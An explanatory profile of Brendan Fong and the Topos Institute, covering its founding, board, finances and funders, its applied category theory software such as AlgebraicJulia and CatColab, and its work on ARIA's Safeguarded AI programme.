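# Brendan Fong and the Topos Institute

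## How Fong and Spivak founded the institute and how it is governed

The Topos Institute is a nonprofit research institute with offices in Berkeley, California, and Oxford, England. The mathematicians Brendan Fong and David Spivak incorporated it in October 2019 to put category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, to public use. Fong is its chief executive. Topos Institute's *FY24 Form 990*, its annual tax filing, gives the mission as "to shape technology for public benefit by advancing sciences of connection and integration". The institute explains that its name means "place", as in a place where academia, industry and society meet. Category theorists also use the word for a certain kind of category.

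### Category theory and its applied branch

Category theory dates from 1945. Mathematicians first used it to carry ideas from one branch of their subject to another, for example from topology (the study of shape) to algebra, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Applied category theory featured in Quanta Magazine*. A category consists of objects and arrows, and each arrow runs from one object to another. Given an arrow f from A to B and an arrow g from B to C, there is always a composite arrow g∘f from A to C. In a chain of three arrows, composing either neighbouring pair first gives the same result, so h∘(g∘f) = (h∘g)∘f. Every object also has an identity arrow to itself, and composing it with another arrow leaves that arrow unchanged. The definition requires nothing else and does not specify what the objects consist of.

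*Can the Most Abstract Math Make the World a Better Place?* (Wolchover, 2026) uses chess as an example. The objects are the legal positions, and an arrow leads from one position to another when a legal move connects them. Composing arrows means playing one move after another, and the identity arrow means leaving the board alone. Tom Leinster, a mathematician at the University of Edinburgh, told Wolchover that the black king could just as well be a saltshaker. It is the king because of how it moves, what it can capture and what can put it in check.

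Applied category theory uses this mathematics to describe systems outside pure mathematics, such as databases, epidemics or machines. Its practitioners hope for careful bookkeeping, among other benefits. John Baez, a mathematical physicist at the University of California, Riverside, gave Wolchover the example of an epidemiologist who types "35" into a conventional program, which doesn't record whether that means 35 dollars, 35 people or 35 doses of a drug. A model that assigns every quantity a kind and allows only certain arrows between kinds prevents such mix-ups.

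They also hope to join models together. In a 2022 lecture that Wolchover watched, Spivak imagined an accountant describing the employees and dollar amounts in a database. A category theorist would turn the description into a category, then connect it to the categories for other databases and spreadsheets to build a model of the whole company.

More than 100 mathematicians now work in the field, which has an annual conference, a journal and many sceptics. Amar Hadzihasanovic of Tallinn University of Technology, who works in the field, told Wolchover that when category theorists offer to rebuild a model from first principles, the modellers ask how long it will take, and that the work requires a large investment before it brings any benefit. The approach has so far been of little use in climate science, where Baez first hoped to help, partly because the existing climate models already work.

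### What each founder brought

Fong came to the subject through climate change. In 2010 Baez started the Azimuth Project as a gathering place for scientists and engineers who wanted to do something about the problem. Baez told Physics Forums that it consisted of a team, a blog, a wiki and a discussion group, and that for a while it produced many educational articles on climate science and energy. The project drew Fong to graduate study, according to a footnote to his March 2025 interview with Eric Gilliam of FreakTakes, a newsletter on how research organisations work.

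Fong comes from a Malaysian Chinese family in Adelaide and took a joint undergraduate degree at the Australian National University and the National University of Singapore. He then studied with Baez, who became one of his advisers for a doctorate in computer science at Oxford, according to Mozilla's *Advancing the future of the internet by making math more inclusive*. He went on to do postdoctoral work in systems engineering and mathematics at the University of Pennsylvania and MIT. He is also a founding executive editor of *Compositionality*, an open-access journal, according to his Topos Institute staff biography, *Brendan Fong*.

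In *Azimuth Project News* (2023), Baez singles out Fong's decorated cospans, a general technique for studying open systems, which are systems with ends where something outside can attach. A cospan is a pair of arrows that point at the same object, written X → N ← Y. For an electrical circuit, N is the set of nodes, and X and Y are the input and output terminals. The decoration is the extra information on N, here the wires and resistors. If a second circuit, Y → M ← Z, has inputs that match the outputs of the first, gluing N to M along Y gives a single circuit from X to Z. Gluing circuits is then composition of arrows in the sense above. Baez and a student, Blake Pollard, used decorated cospans to study open networks of chemical reactions, and another student, Kenny Courser, later simplified the technique.

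Spivak came to this work through databases. He finished a doctorate at UC Berkeley in 2007 and spent a decade as a researcher at MIT, where he worked with people in fields from materials science to aeronautics, according to Topos Institute's *David Spivak*. He also wrote *Category Theory for the Sciences* (2014) and co-founded Conexus AI, a data-integration company. In Topos Institute's *Topos in 2021* (2021), a collection of year-end notes by the staff, he reported major progress, after twelve years of trying, on bringing database querying and aggregation (such as totals and averages) into a single mathematical framework. Fong told Wolchover that Spivak had an imperative to make the world legible: "The thing he hates most in the world is miscommunication."

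Fong and Spivak wrote a textbook together, which Cambridge University Press published as *An Invitation to Applied Category Theory*. Spivak keeps a free version on his website under the title *Seven Sketches in Compositionality*. Each of the book's seven chapters starts from an application, such as databases or electrical circuits. The two also taught the material at MIT, and the course is free to watch on MIT OpenCourseWare.

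### Why Fong left the university path

Both founders were at MIT until the end of 2020. Fong told Gilliam that he left mostly because of the incentives in academia. Postdocs, tenure and awards all go to individuals, he said, and he wanted to work in a team. Departments often want breadth, so they seldom hire several people from one small field, and starting Topos was the only way the founders could find to work every day with the best people in theirs. Universities also give researchers little reason to spend years maintaining software and supporting its users, which Fong wanted to do, with publications as a means to that end. A start-up would have avoided some of these constraints, but in his view start-ups cannot tackle deep technical risk, and he did not want to organise the work around what is best for investors. According to Mozilla's profile, Fong also found that academic culture encouraged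 people to solve hard problems for their own sake and to publish to impress one another.

Fong gave these reasons four years after the move, in an interview that was also an advertisement for a job in Oxford. The interviewer was sympathetic and sketched much of the comparison before Fong agreed with it. Even so, the point about breadth seems strong to me for fields of this size, because a department that already employs one category theorist has little reason to want five.

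### From planning to open offices

Different accounts put the founding in 2018, 2019 or 2020, mostly because they date different events. Idealist's *Topos Institute*, a profile on a job board for nonprofits, gives November 2018, but no legal body existed then. According to Topos Institute's *Spring 2021 Report* (2021), the founders spent ten months on "vision setting and community building" before they incorporated, so the November date must mark roughly the start of planning. During those months, in early 2019, Spivak ran into Tish Tanski at a wedding. Tanski had never heard of category theory, but she had run the Maine Science and Technology Commission and launched an autism research programme at Harvard Medical School. Fong wrote in Topos Institute's *Join Topos as a senior leader in finance and operations!* (2022) that the institute would not have got as far as it had without her running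 its operations early on.

The institute was incorporated in California in October 2019. In January 2020, the IRS (2020) granted it federal tax exemption as a public charity, effective 9 October 2019. The California Franchise Tax Board's *Exempt Acknowledgement Letter* (2020), dated 16 June, acknowledged its state tax exemption with the same effective date. Exemption normally runs from the date of incorporation, so the institute was probably incorporated on 9 October 2019.

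Idealist's profile also dates the first employees to January 2020, which is hard to reconcile with the institute's tax return. Topos Institute's *FY20 Form 990*, which covers October 2019 to September 2020, reports seven volunteers and no spending on salaries. Spivak called 2021 his first year "fully employed" there. Someone may have held an unpaid post from January 2020, or the date may be a mistake for January 2021, which would better fit the profile's statement that the Berkeley headquarters would open "over the next few months".

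Fong and Spivak left MIT at the end of 2020, and in January 2021 they held an online party for what Fong (2021), in *Welcome to the Topos Blog*, calls the institute's "official Day 1". A founding date of 2020 can therefore refer either to the tax exemption or to the founders' departure from MIT. The offices in Berkeley and Oxford opened in the middle of 2021. In his year-end note, Fong wrote that he had learned about health insurance law, indirect cost rates on government contracts, and cheap ways to furnish an office.

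Besides the two founders, the institute named four researchers in its spring 2021 report:

- Valeria de Paiva, a logician who had held senior research posts in industry and academia
- Evan Patterson, a data scientist with a Stanford doctorate and the lead developer of AlgebraicJulia, a family of open-source modelling software
- Tim Hosgood, a mathematician who worked on applications to quantum computing and the translation of texts
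- Toby Smithe, a neuroscientist then finishing a doctorate at Oxford

Baez and Eugenia Cheng, who writes popular books on mathematics, served as advisers.

The founding board had three members, all unpaid. Ilyas Khan, founder and chief executive of Cambridge Quantum Computing, chaired the board, working about two hours a week. Spivak was secretary and treasurer. The third member, Edward Kmett, was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a prominent figure in the Haskell programming community. Fong ran the institute but did not sit on the board. Khan's company and his foundation were early donors, and Fong told Gilliam that Khan had also supplied "mentorship, courage, and connections".

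### Who runs it now

Fong still oversees coordination and strategic planning. He signs the tax returns as chief executive officer, though people sometimes call him the executive director. Spivak began as chief scientist, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board*, and is now Senior Scientist, Institute Fellow and treasurer of the American body. He leads the research group on collective intelligence. In June 2023 the institute announced Shaowei Lin as Director of Research. Tanski and Baez have moved to advisory roles, Baez as Senior Advisor.

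The American board had grown to five voting members, according to the return for the fiscal year ending September 2024. Four counted as independent, which on this form means roughly that they take no pay from the institute and have no substantial dealings with it. The fifth is presumably Spivak, who is on the staff. Khan was still chair in December 2023, according to SCAI's *Ilyas KHAN* (2023), a biography for a Singapore conference on AI.

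Brandon Liu chairs a separate audit committee, whose other members are David Balaban, Grace Lyo and Mai Nguyen. On its rating page, *Topos Institute*, Charity Navigator gives the institute full marks for audit oversight and for having no loans to or from its officers. It bases those marks on the institute's own answers on its tax form, so they are evidence of little more than sound procedure on paper.

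The Oxford office now has its own legal body, Topos Research UK. Topos Institute's *Legal information* describes the institute and Topos Research UK as legally independent organisations with a common mission. Khan and Anton De Piro D'Amico Inguanez became trustees of the British body on 8 July 2024, and Fong joined them on 13 February 2025, according to the Charity Commission's *Trustees TOPOS RESEARCH UK*. Khan chairs this board too. A month after Fong's appointment, de Paiva wrote in *Topos@4* (2025) that the Oxford body was "now a reality" and that the institute had tripled in size since it started. Topos Research UK was registered as a charity on 26 January 2026. Its objects are to advance education and promote research in mathematics, computer science, and science and technology studies, according to the register information in *TOPOS RESEARCH UK*.

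The two bodies are legally independent but close in practice. Two of the three British trustees are the American institute's chief executive and its founding chair. Topos Institute's *FY25 Financial Statements* are consolidated, unlike the previous year's, and under American accounting rules a nonprofit generally consolidates an organisation it controls. The second organisation in those accounts is most likely the one in Oxford. Fong is one of three people legally responsible for the British charity, while in California he answers to a board on which he has no listed seat.

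## Where the money comes from and what it pays for

The institute's first funding came from American defence research money and gifts from donors worried about the risks of AI. According to its spring 2021 report, it had raised a total of $1.6 million. Grants and contracts brought in $947,260, foundations $608,574, corporations $47,300 and individuals $19,630, assuming the labels on its chart are in the same order as the figures.

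The grants and contracts came from the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research, the Georgia Institute of Technology and the Foundational Questions Institute, a charity that funds research in fundamental physics. The Air Force and the charity supported Spivak's research on intelligence that arises from many interacting parts, such as neurons or people. Georgia Tech paid for Patterson's modelling software. Khan gave through his company and his Stanhill Foundation. Fong, Spivak, Kmett and Tanski were among the six individual donors.

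Some of the $1.6 million was still only promised. Tax returns for the first two fiscal years, which run from October to September, show revenue of $1.19 million, even though the second year ended months after the report came out. The remaining $400,000 or more was presumably in awards that the institute had won but not yet earned.

### What the AI-risk funders said they were paying for

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Jed McCaleb, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, gave money to the Topos Institute through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund evaluates applications from organisations "concerned with the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life". Its assessors use the donors' priorities as guidance but do not have to follow them.

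The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) lists $151,000 from Tallinn and $144,000 from McCaleb for Topos. It gives the purpose as "Conditional support" but does not state the condition. Every other grant on the list is for general support.

Later grants came without that label. Tallinn's next listed grant was $450,000 for general support, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021). In 2024 the assessors, by then divided into three panels, recommended another $213,000 for general support. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) shows that the whole sum came from the three-person "Freedom Track". The main panel recommended $11.78 million that year, none of it for Topos. In 2025 the main panel contributed only $7,000 of the $220,000 recommended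 for Topos, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

The fund said in 2020 that its process favours applications that excite at least one assessor, so much of this support may reflect the enthusiasm of one or two assessors. The figures are recommendations, and the fund warns that some may never become grants.

Only one early payment had a stated purpose related to AI risk. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which then housed another early backer, the Long-Term Future Fund, paid for an online summit in May 2021 on new foundations for AI safety. Hirsh writes in *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary* that the event grew out of exchanges with researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Kmett worked. Otherwise, these funders mostly supported the institute as a whole and let its staff choose what to research.

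### Revenue and spending by year

The figures below for 2020 to 2024 come from the tax returns in ProPublica's Nonprofit Explorer, and the 2025 figures come from Topos Institute's *Consolidated Financial Statements*.

| Fiscal year | Revenue | Expenses | Surplus or deficit | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $256,371 | $89,299 | $167,072 | $169,072 |
| 2021 | $938,060 | $671,858 | $266,202 | $435,274 |
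| 2022 | $1,449,330 | $1,131,868 | $317,462 | $752,736 |
| 2023 | $1,973,631 | $1,700,639 | $272,992 | $1,025,729 |
| 2024 | $1,830,535 | $1,901,519 | −$70,984 | $954,745 |
| 2025 | $2,717,916 | $2,456,173 | $261,743 | $1,216,488 |

Three-quarters of the increase in income in 2025 came from Topos Research UK, which is now part of the consolidated accounts and brought in about $658,000 from outside the group. The American institute's own income grew by about an eighth.

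Governments supplied $1.77 million in 2025, or 65% of revenue, up from 54% the year before. The US federal share fell from 53% to 34% over the same period, mostly because other income grew. Federal funding itself fell by only about $50,000, to about $920,000.

Topos Research UK took in $582,279 of government money. The American institute recorded roughly another $260,000 of government income that did not come from federal agencies. Much of that was probably British too. At the end of the year UK agencies owed the group about $192,000, but Topos Research UK had only $99,254 in grants outstanding from all sources, so the agencies must have owed the rest to the American institute. If the whole $260,000 was British, the UK government paid about $840,000 in 2025, nearly as much as the US government.

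These totals come from very few funders. The public copy of the 2024 tax return omits contributors' names but lists the nine largest amounts, which make up 94% of that year's contributions. The top two, $619,317 and $359,303, add up to within $2,000 of the government grants reported on the same return, so two federal sources probably provided more than half of the institute's revenue.

On its *Team* page, Topos Institute thanks private donors including Tallinn, McCaleb, Khan's foundation, Blake Borgeson, Wesley Phoa and Margaret Morgan, and Quantinuum, the company that Cambridge Quantum Computing became after a merger. The 2024 return lists Khan, Phoa, Borgeson and Kmett as the four unpaid directors. All four have given money, personally or through a foundation or company, so the people who oversee Fong have also paid for his work. Donors often sit on charity boards, and a director who gives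 to the charity can still count as independent on the tax form.

### What the money pays for

Salaries, benefits and payroll taxes made up 71% of spending in 2025, and rent was $181,983. The pay scale is fairly flat. On the 2024 return, Fong received $131,275 plus $19,323 in benefits, and Patterson, a research scientist, received $124,359 before benefits. Research accounted for $1.11 million of that year's programme spending, compared with $75,447 for workshops and conferences and $66,099 for education, according to Topos Institute.

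Management and general costs came to $857,379 in 2025, about 35% of all spending, up from 31% in 2023. Half of the 2025 amount went to salaries, and much of the rest to accountants, lawyers, consultants and other professional advisers. Total legal costs rose from $18,739 to $81,546 in the British body's first year, and setting it up is a likely cause.

A 35% share is high, and above the 22% that the institute projected for administration in 2021. But some government grants reimburse indirect costs, so funders cover part of these costs. The management figure also probably includes some fundraising. The 2021 projection set aside a further 8% for fundraising, but the institute reported spending only $3,618 on it in 2025, which surely understates the effort of an organisation whose chief executive looks for contracts and donors.

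### Fong's funding model

Fong wants a mixture of contracts and undirected funds, which are gifts and grants with no deliverable set by the funder. He told FreakTakes in March 2025 that undirected funds had been "around a third of our total funding so far". He said they paid for finding out what does and doesn't work for a new kind of research organisation.

The accounts are consistent with that estimate, though the share seems to have dropped since. Private money recorded as having no donor restrictions made up 43% of revenue across 2023 and 2024. The truly unrestricted share was at most that, because the figure also includes earmarked gifts that the institute spent in the year it received them. In 2025 the figure was 22%.

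Contracts usually begin when a programme manager who already knows the institute's work asks for a proof of concept in a field such as epidemiology. The manager may work at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency; ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency; or a company. The team then studies the field, often with specialists, and builds software for it on top of the institute's core libraries. By Fong's count, the institute had won only ten contracts in its history.

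He estimated that at least half of the money from the early DARPA contracts paid for work the institute would have done anyway with an undirected National Science Foundation grant. He wants that share to be as close to 100% as possible. Nobody outside the institute can check the estimate, since it depends on what the staff would have done with different money.

The target is somewhat at odds with another of Fong's views, that contracts keep the researchers in touch with real problems. If every contract paid only for work already planned, the contracts could hardly change the plan. Fong deals with this by choosing partners whose problems raise questions the institute wants to study anyway. That seems workable with ten contracts, but it would be harder if the institute needed thirty to cover its payroll.

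Gilliam compares Topos to Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), the contractor that built the first ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. In Gilliam's account, a firm like this looks for technically new projects, builds things for actual users and organises its teams more flexibly than a university does. The firm depends on contracts for its income and has to keep winning them.

As an alternative, Fong considers the focused research organisation, a nonprofit team that raises a large sum at the start to reach a defined technical goal within a set number of years. Gilliam asked what he would do with $50 million over seven years. Fong said it was too early for that much, but "a modest amount", perhaps $10 million, would pay for groundwork on CatColab, the institute's environment for building models together. He said he would still look for contracts, and that being short of money gives the institute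 a reason to stay close to partners with concrete needs.

Ten million dollars, though modest compared with fifty million, is more than the institute's total revenue of $9.2 million over its first six fiscal years. A grant of that size would free Fong from most of the pressure to find work, which he credits with keeping the research useful. He described the balance as unsettled. He asks whether the institute is doing too much research for its own sake, but also whether contracts stop it from following a promising new idea.

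Fong had already decided against both a university and a start-up when he left MIT. Gilliam added another argument against start-ups, that venture investors generally want markets of about $1 billion or more and prefer engineering problems to scientific ones. Topos isn't bound by those preferences, but it is limited to whatever DARPA or ARIA happens to be funding. Fong agreed with that description.

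### The FTX grant

The institute has returned money on principle at least once. In August 2022 the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, awarded it $30,000 towards a research retreat planned for January 2023 as a sequel to the 2021 summit. FTX collapsed that November amid allegations of severe financial mismanagement.

On 19 November 2022 the institute published its *Statement on Topos and the FTX Foundation*. The institute said that FTX's conduct did not appear to fit its own values, and that it had begun to decline the grant and return the money in full. It had received nothing else from the foundation and had taken the foundation's logo off its list of supporters. It hoped the returned funds would help repay the people who had lost money.

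More than ten months after the announcement, the institute had not yet repaid the money. Topos Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2023 list $30,000 of "grant refunding" among its debts at 30 September. A year later the debt was gone, and the *Financial Statements* for 2024 record a payment of the same amount, so the institute paid between October 2023 and September 2024. Neither set of accounts names FTX, but the amount and the timing leave little doubt that this was the FTX money. The delay may be related to the bankruptcy, which left it unclear for a time who should receive returned gifts.

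The decision cost the institute little, since the sum was 1.5% of its 2023 revenue and it finished that year with a surplus of $272,992. The episode is good evidence that Fong's team will publicly explain an embarrassing grant and return it, but much less evidence of what they would do if an embarrassing funder paid for a third of the staff.

### Military and government funders

The institute lists DARPA and the Air Force research office among its supporters. Its accounts do not separate defence money from civilian science grants, so the American military contributed at most the federal share, which was 34% in 2025.

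Fong has spoken about this money in terms of independence, and estimated that half of it paid for work already planned. He and Gilliam did not discuss military use in the interview, and Gilliam did not ask him about any criticism of the defence contracts. The institute thanks the agencies on its supporters page without comment.

An obvious objection is that a charity for public benefit should not help armed forces build better systems. The institute's strongest defence is that it shares its work openly, as it promised in 2021. Epidemiologists and weapons designers alike can use a theorem or software package that the Air Force paid for. Weapons designers could still use it if the Air Force had paid nothing, so turning down defence money would not prevent military use. But a funder can influence which problems the staff work on first. Contracts begin with a programme manager's needs, and the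 part of the DARPA money that went to unplanned work deserves the closest scrutiny.

American tax law counts government money as public support. By that measure, about 74% of the institute's support in the five years to September 2024 was public, well above the one-third that a charity of this type needs.

Dependence also makes the budget fragile. The institute had $2.69 million in conditional grants and contracts still to come at the end of September 2023, and $715,379 a year later. Government revenue during the year explains only half of that drop, and the accounts include no reason for the rest. By September 2025 the figure was back up to $2.36 million, and the group's cash and certificates of deposit would have covered about five months of spending.

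British funding spreads that risk over a second government but brings risks of its own, since one official's change of mind was enough to redirect the work. The institute's ARIA work belongs to Safeguarded AI, a programme that seeks strong evidence that AI is safe to use in critical systems. That purpose is closer to the institute's mission than most defence research is. *Category Theorists in AI* (2025) puts the programme's budget at £59 million. According to *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)*, the programme's director, David Dalrymple, later changed the plan and separated all but a few of the category theory teams from the main project, leaving the separated teams free to work on whatever they liked. David Jaz Myers of Topos Research UK had been due to combine all the teams' mathematics into one framework.

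## Turning category theory into software for shared models

Fong wants software that lets people with different expertise build one model together. The institute calls the larger aim collective sense-making. Topos Institute's *Work* describes sense-making as turning raw experience and data into narratives and understanding. Sense-making becomes collective when people who see the world differently do it together. The institute expects them to keep disagreeing, and it wants users to remember which parts of the work technology cannot do for them.

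### Water in two sciences

Fong illustrated the problem for FreakTakes with water. An oceanographer mapping the Pacific has a particular idea of what water is and which of its features matter. An atmospheric physicist cares less about ice and much more about vapour and clouds, and may also treat wind speed or sunlight differently. A climate model needs both scientists, but the things they are talking about only partly overlap.

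Fong's approach is to write down each field's concepts and the relationships among them, then map one field's onto another's. He compares "water" to a column heading in a database, which has meaning only through its relationships to other things, such as what plankton need. A single concept in one field may correspond to a web of relationships in another, and Fong wants software to keep track of the translation.

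Fong wants such a tool to be like the spreadsheet, which people in almost any field can use. But spreadsheet users have to turn their ideas into numbers and formulas, and he wants them to be able to keep the concepts they use in their own work. He also wants the tool to hold descriptions of the world instead of instructions to a computer. The big climate models contain millions of lines of instructions, often in the old programming language Fortran, and he thinks writing them this way hides how the different sciences in them interact.

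### Schemas and data

A database's schema lists the kinds of things in the data and the links between them. Ink & Switch is a software research lab that works with the institute. Its essay *Changing the Frame* uses a public sample of American airline itineraries, stored in three tables. A row in Coupon represents one flight, a row in Market represents one direction of a trip, and a row in Ticket represents the whole itinerary.

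The schema is a small category with three objects, Coupon, Market and Ticket. One arrow, m, runs from Coupon to Market, and another, t, runs from Market to Ticket, so their composite t∘m runs from Coupon to Ticket. The airline data also have a direct link, c, from Coupon to Ticket. A modeller can add the equation c = t∘m, which requires the direct link to lead to the same ticket as the route through Market.

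The data are then a functor F, a structure-preserving map from the schema to sets. F assigns a set of rows to each object and a function between those sets to each arrow. For example, F(m) takes every flight to its market. To preserve structure, F must satisfy F(t∘m) = F(t)∘F(m) and send identity arrows to identity functions. If one flight's direct link leads to the wrong ticket, the tables violate the equation and the software reports the error. Once the equation holds, the direct link is redundant, so the modeller can delete that column and let the software compute it on demand.

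A translation between two scientists' fields is also a structure-preserving map, this time between their schemas. Let G be such a map from schema C to schema D. If F is data arranged by D, then the composite F∘G is the same data rearranged to fit C. G may send a single arrow in C to a long path of arrows in D, so a simple link in one field can correspond to a chain of relationships in the other. Spivak published this account of moving data between schemas in 2012.

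### Joining an epidemic model to a vaccination model

Scientific models can also be data of this kind. Epidemiologists often draw stock-and-flow diagrams, with boxes (stocks) for groups of people and arrows (flows) for movement between groups. A simplified schema for these diagrams has two objects, Stock and Flow, and two arrows from Flow to Stock, one for where a flow starts and one for where it ends. A simple epidemic model has three rows in its Stock table (susceptible, infected and recovered) and two in its Flow table (infection and recovery), with a formula for the rate of each flow.

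In an example town of 1,000 people, 990 are susceptible and 10 are infected. With an infection rate of 0.3 a day, new infections start at 0.3 × 990 × 10 ÷ 1,000 = 2.97 people a day. With a recovery rate of 0.1 a day, recoveries start at one person a day. A second team builds a vaccination model with two stocks, susceptible and vaccinated, and one flow that moves 2% of the susceptible people a day, initially 19.8 people.

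Both teams mark their susceptible stock as the shared part. The software puts the rows of both models together and treats the two susceptible rows as one, which leaves four stocks and three flows. Category theorists call this kind of gluing a pushout. The rates of change on the shared stock add up:

| Stock | People at start | Epidemic model, per day | Vaccination model, per day | Joined model, per day |
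|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptible | 990 | −2.97 | −19.80 | −22.77 |
| Infected | 10 | +1.97 | – | +1.97 |
| Recovered | 0 | +1.00 | – | +1.00 |
| Vaccinated | 0 | – | +19.80 | +19.80 |

The last column sums to zero because every flow adds to one stock exactly what it takes from another, so joining the models does not remove anyone from the population.

StockFlow, the epidemiology package that Baez helped build, joins diagrams of stocks and flows using decorated cospans, which Fong used in his doctoral work to join circuits. The stocks take the place of the circuit's nodes, people take the place of current, and the flows and their formulas are the decoration.

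The mathematics guarantees that the shared stock is the same kind of thing in both models, that every flow starts and ends at a stock that exists, and that the equations of the whole model follow from those of its parts. It is not evidence for the rate of 0.3, or for the assumption that the vaccine works immediately and for everyone.

Joining the models can itself introduce errors. Suppose the first team's formula divides by the town's population, which it computes as susceptible plus infected plus recovered. That total is correct in the team's own model but leaves out vaccinated people in the joined one. Once 500 people have been vaccinated, the formula divides by 500 instead of 1,000, which doubles each susceptible person's calculated risk of infection. The teams can fix this by sharing the population total as well, but someone has to notice the error first.

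### From AlgebraicJulia to CatColab

AlgebraicJulia, which Patterson leads, first put these ideas into working code. With Owen Lynch and James Fairbanks, who is now at the University of Florida, he designed the data structures that store schemas and their data. Topos Institute's *Software* lists a general framework, Catlab, and packages for more specific jobs, such as building dynamical systems or simulating individual agents. Fong has acted more as an advocate. He took AlgebraicJulia into a Mozilla support programme and told Mozilla that the public should benefit from the theories without mastering them.

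Nate Osgood, a computer scientist at the University of Saskatchewan, was working on Canada's pandemic response when he found that existing software did not let experts from different fields combine what they knew, so he and Baez developed the StockFlow package with colleagues, including some at Topos. According to Wolchover, one specialist can model how health disparities affect infection, for example, and others can join that model to their own.

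Decapodes does a similar job for physics. Users write differential equations, including ones for quantities that vary across space, such as fluid flow, and build large systems from smaller ones. A separate research group, GATAS, develops Decapodes. *More Flexible Interfaces for Specifying Simulations of Systems in CatColab* (Cuffaro, 2026) describes how the institute is connecting Decapodes to CatColab, the web application that is now the institute's main software project.

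All the Julia packages require programming. Patterson (2024) announced CatColab as a way for people with no training in category theory, or in mathematics generally, to use its modelling languages. Several people can edit a model at once, as in Google Docs. They first choose what the institute calls a logic, such as database schemas or biochemical networks, and then build a model in it. According to the Topos Institute's *CatColab*, the software keeps the model strictly separate from any analysis of it, so a simulation cannot change the model's assumptions unnoticed.

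The first test version came out in October 2024, and Carlson (2025) announced an alpha release the following February in *CatColab 0.2*. Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.4* (2026), published in January, added Petri nets, which are diagrams of processes that consume some things and produce others. A user can simulate a Petri net with differential equations or with chance events, or check whether it can ever reach a given state. Chance matters in small outbreaks because, with the rates above and a single infected person, the epidemic dies out by luck about one time in three, which the differential equations cannot show.

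The January release also let users put one model inside another. The developers' example uses a two-part model in which more prey leads to more predators and more predators lead to fewer prey. A user can insert it twice, once for foxes and rabbits and once for rabbits and grass, with both copies sharing the rabbits.

The institute had talked about this capability for years. At first it worked only for the simplest of CatColab's logics, which the developers call discrete theories. These appear to exclude Petri nets and stock-and-flow diagrams. If so, users of the January version could not have joined the epidemic and vaccination models this way, though users of the older Julia packages could.

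### Modelling with language models

In September 2026 the institute published the first part of Patterson's essay *Changing the Frame*, which is about how people should build formal models now that large language models can write much of the code. A "frame" is the language and rules someone uses to write a model. Spreadsheets and general programming languages have loose frames that accept almost anything. Teams make up for this with a shared understanding of how the parts should work, which a language model does not have. According to Ink & Switch, coding agents therefore bring large short-term gains while the code gradually loses its coherence.

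The proposed remedy is a stricter schema that is easy to change. In the airline example, the user first asks a language model for a schema that contains only the stated links and treats every other column as plain text. The language model imports the data, and a conventional program, the type checker, checks every link. The user then tightens the rules by requiring years to be whole numbers and every ticket to have at least one market. The language model suggests further rules, and many, but not all, pass when the type checker tests them against the data. Later the user asks for a larger change, giving airports their own table instead of repeating their details in every other table.

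The division of labour is sensible because a reliable program catches the language model's bad guesses. But the type checker can confirm only that a rule holds in the data at hand. The airline file is a random sample of one quarter's itineraries, so a rule might hold there by accident. The essay is also a demonstration by the developers, and it gives no error rates and no comparison with a language model working in an ordinary database.

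The essay rejects going further, as some people would, and letting language models handle formal models entirely while humans talk to the language models only in plain language. It objects even if this is technically feasible, because building a model forces people to sharpen their own ideas.

### The case for Safeguarded AI

Fong makes a similar argument about AI in critical systems. He told FreakTakes that AI might help run Britain's power grid, by balancing loads or choosing sites for new power stations, but that a mistake could cause great economic harm and even deaths. He proposes that engineers and others who understand the grid build a precise model of it that people can inspect, and agree on limits that no plan may break. AI systems would then propose plans inside a sandbox, where software would test each plan against the model and, where possible, prove that it stays within the limits.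 People could check the proposals this way without having to trust the AI's reasoning. Fong says this process would produce very strong evidence of safety, "almost guarantees".

ARIA's programme pays Topos Research UK to develop part of the theory. According to *Category Theorists in AI*, David Jaz Myers leads the project with Lynch, Spivak, Fairbanks and Sophie Libkind, and they aim to build a framework in which experts and computers can design an auditable model of the setting where an AI will operate.

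The framework has to support proofs about large systems, which are much easier to build from proofs about the parts. Patterson (2026), in *Call for applications*, gives the example of a chemical plant whose tanks must never overfill. If each tank and pipe meets certain conditions, and the connections between them meet others, a compositionality theorem proves that the whole plant is safe.

Spivak's work on polynomial functors is relevant to this problem. A polynomial functor resembles a school polynomial and describes the interface between a system and its surroundings. In y² + 3y + 1, the term y² stands for one visible condition of the system with two possible inputs. The term 3y stands for three conditions with one possible input each, and the 1 stands for a condition with none. A machine with this interface shows a condition, receives an input and updates its hidden state. Because the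 possible inputs depend on the condition shown, the theory can describe systems whose connections change as they run.

Within the institute's framework, researchers have proved results like the one in the chemical-plant example for generalised Moore machines, which update their state with each input and give an output determined by that state. They have not yet done so for models joined by shared variables, such as two tanks that share the pressure and flow in a pipe. In November 2026 the institute advertised for a postdoctoral researcher to work on that case. The epidemic models above are also joined by shared variables, the kind of composition Fong studied in his doctorate. The institute can join such models but is still working out how to verify the result.

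The institute has delivered theory and usable prototypes, but no verified power grid. Topos Institute's *Growing the Topos tech team* (May 2025) described much of the institute's work to that point as basic research demonstrated through software prototypes. Ink & Switch's *Tenfold* includes a preview of CatColab running inside Patchwork, the lab's collaborative software, as part of the ARIA programme.

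ARIA has meanwhile moved away from Fong's example. In November 2025 Dalrymple cancelled plans for a team to train specialised AI for the programme. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire the needed skills anyway. ARIA later dropped a second round of projects on physical systems such as energy grids and made cybersecurity the main application.

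Nora Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple as director. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, she moves the £18 million once meant for machine learning into tools and sets the programme's end for late 2027. She cites CatColab and still lists energy among the fields the programme hopes to reach as the tools mature. According to ARIA's web page for the programme, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, the change of director did not affect contracts for the tools. The new focus makes some sense, since proofs about software depend less on guesses about weather and human behaviour than proofs about a power grid.

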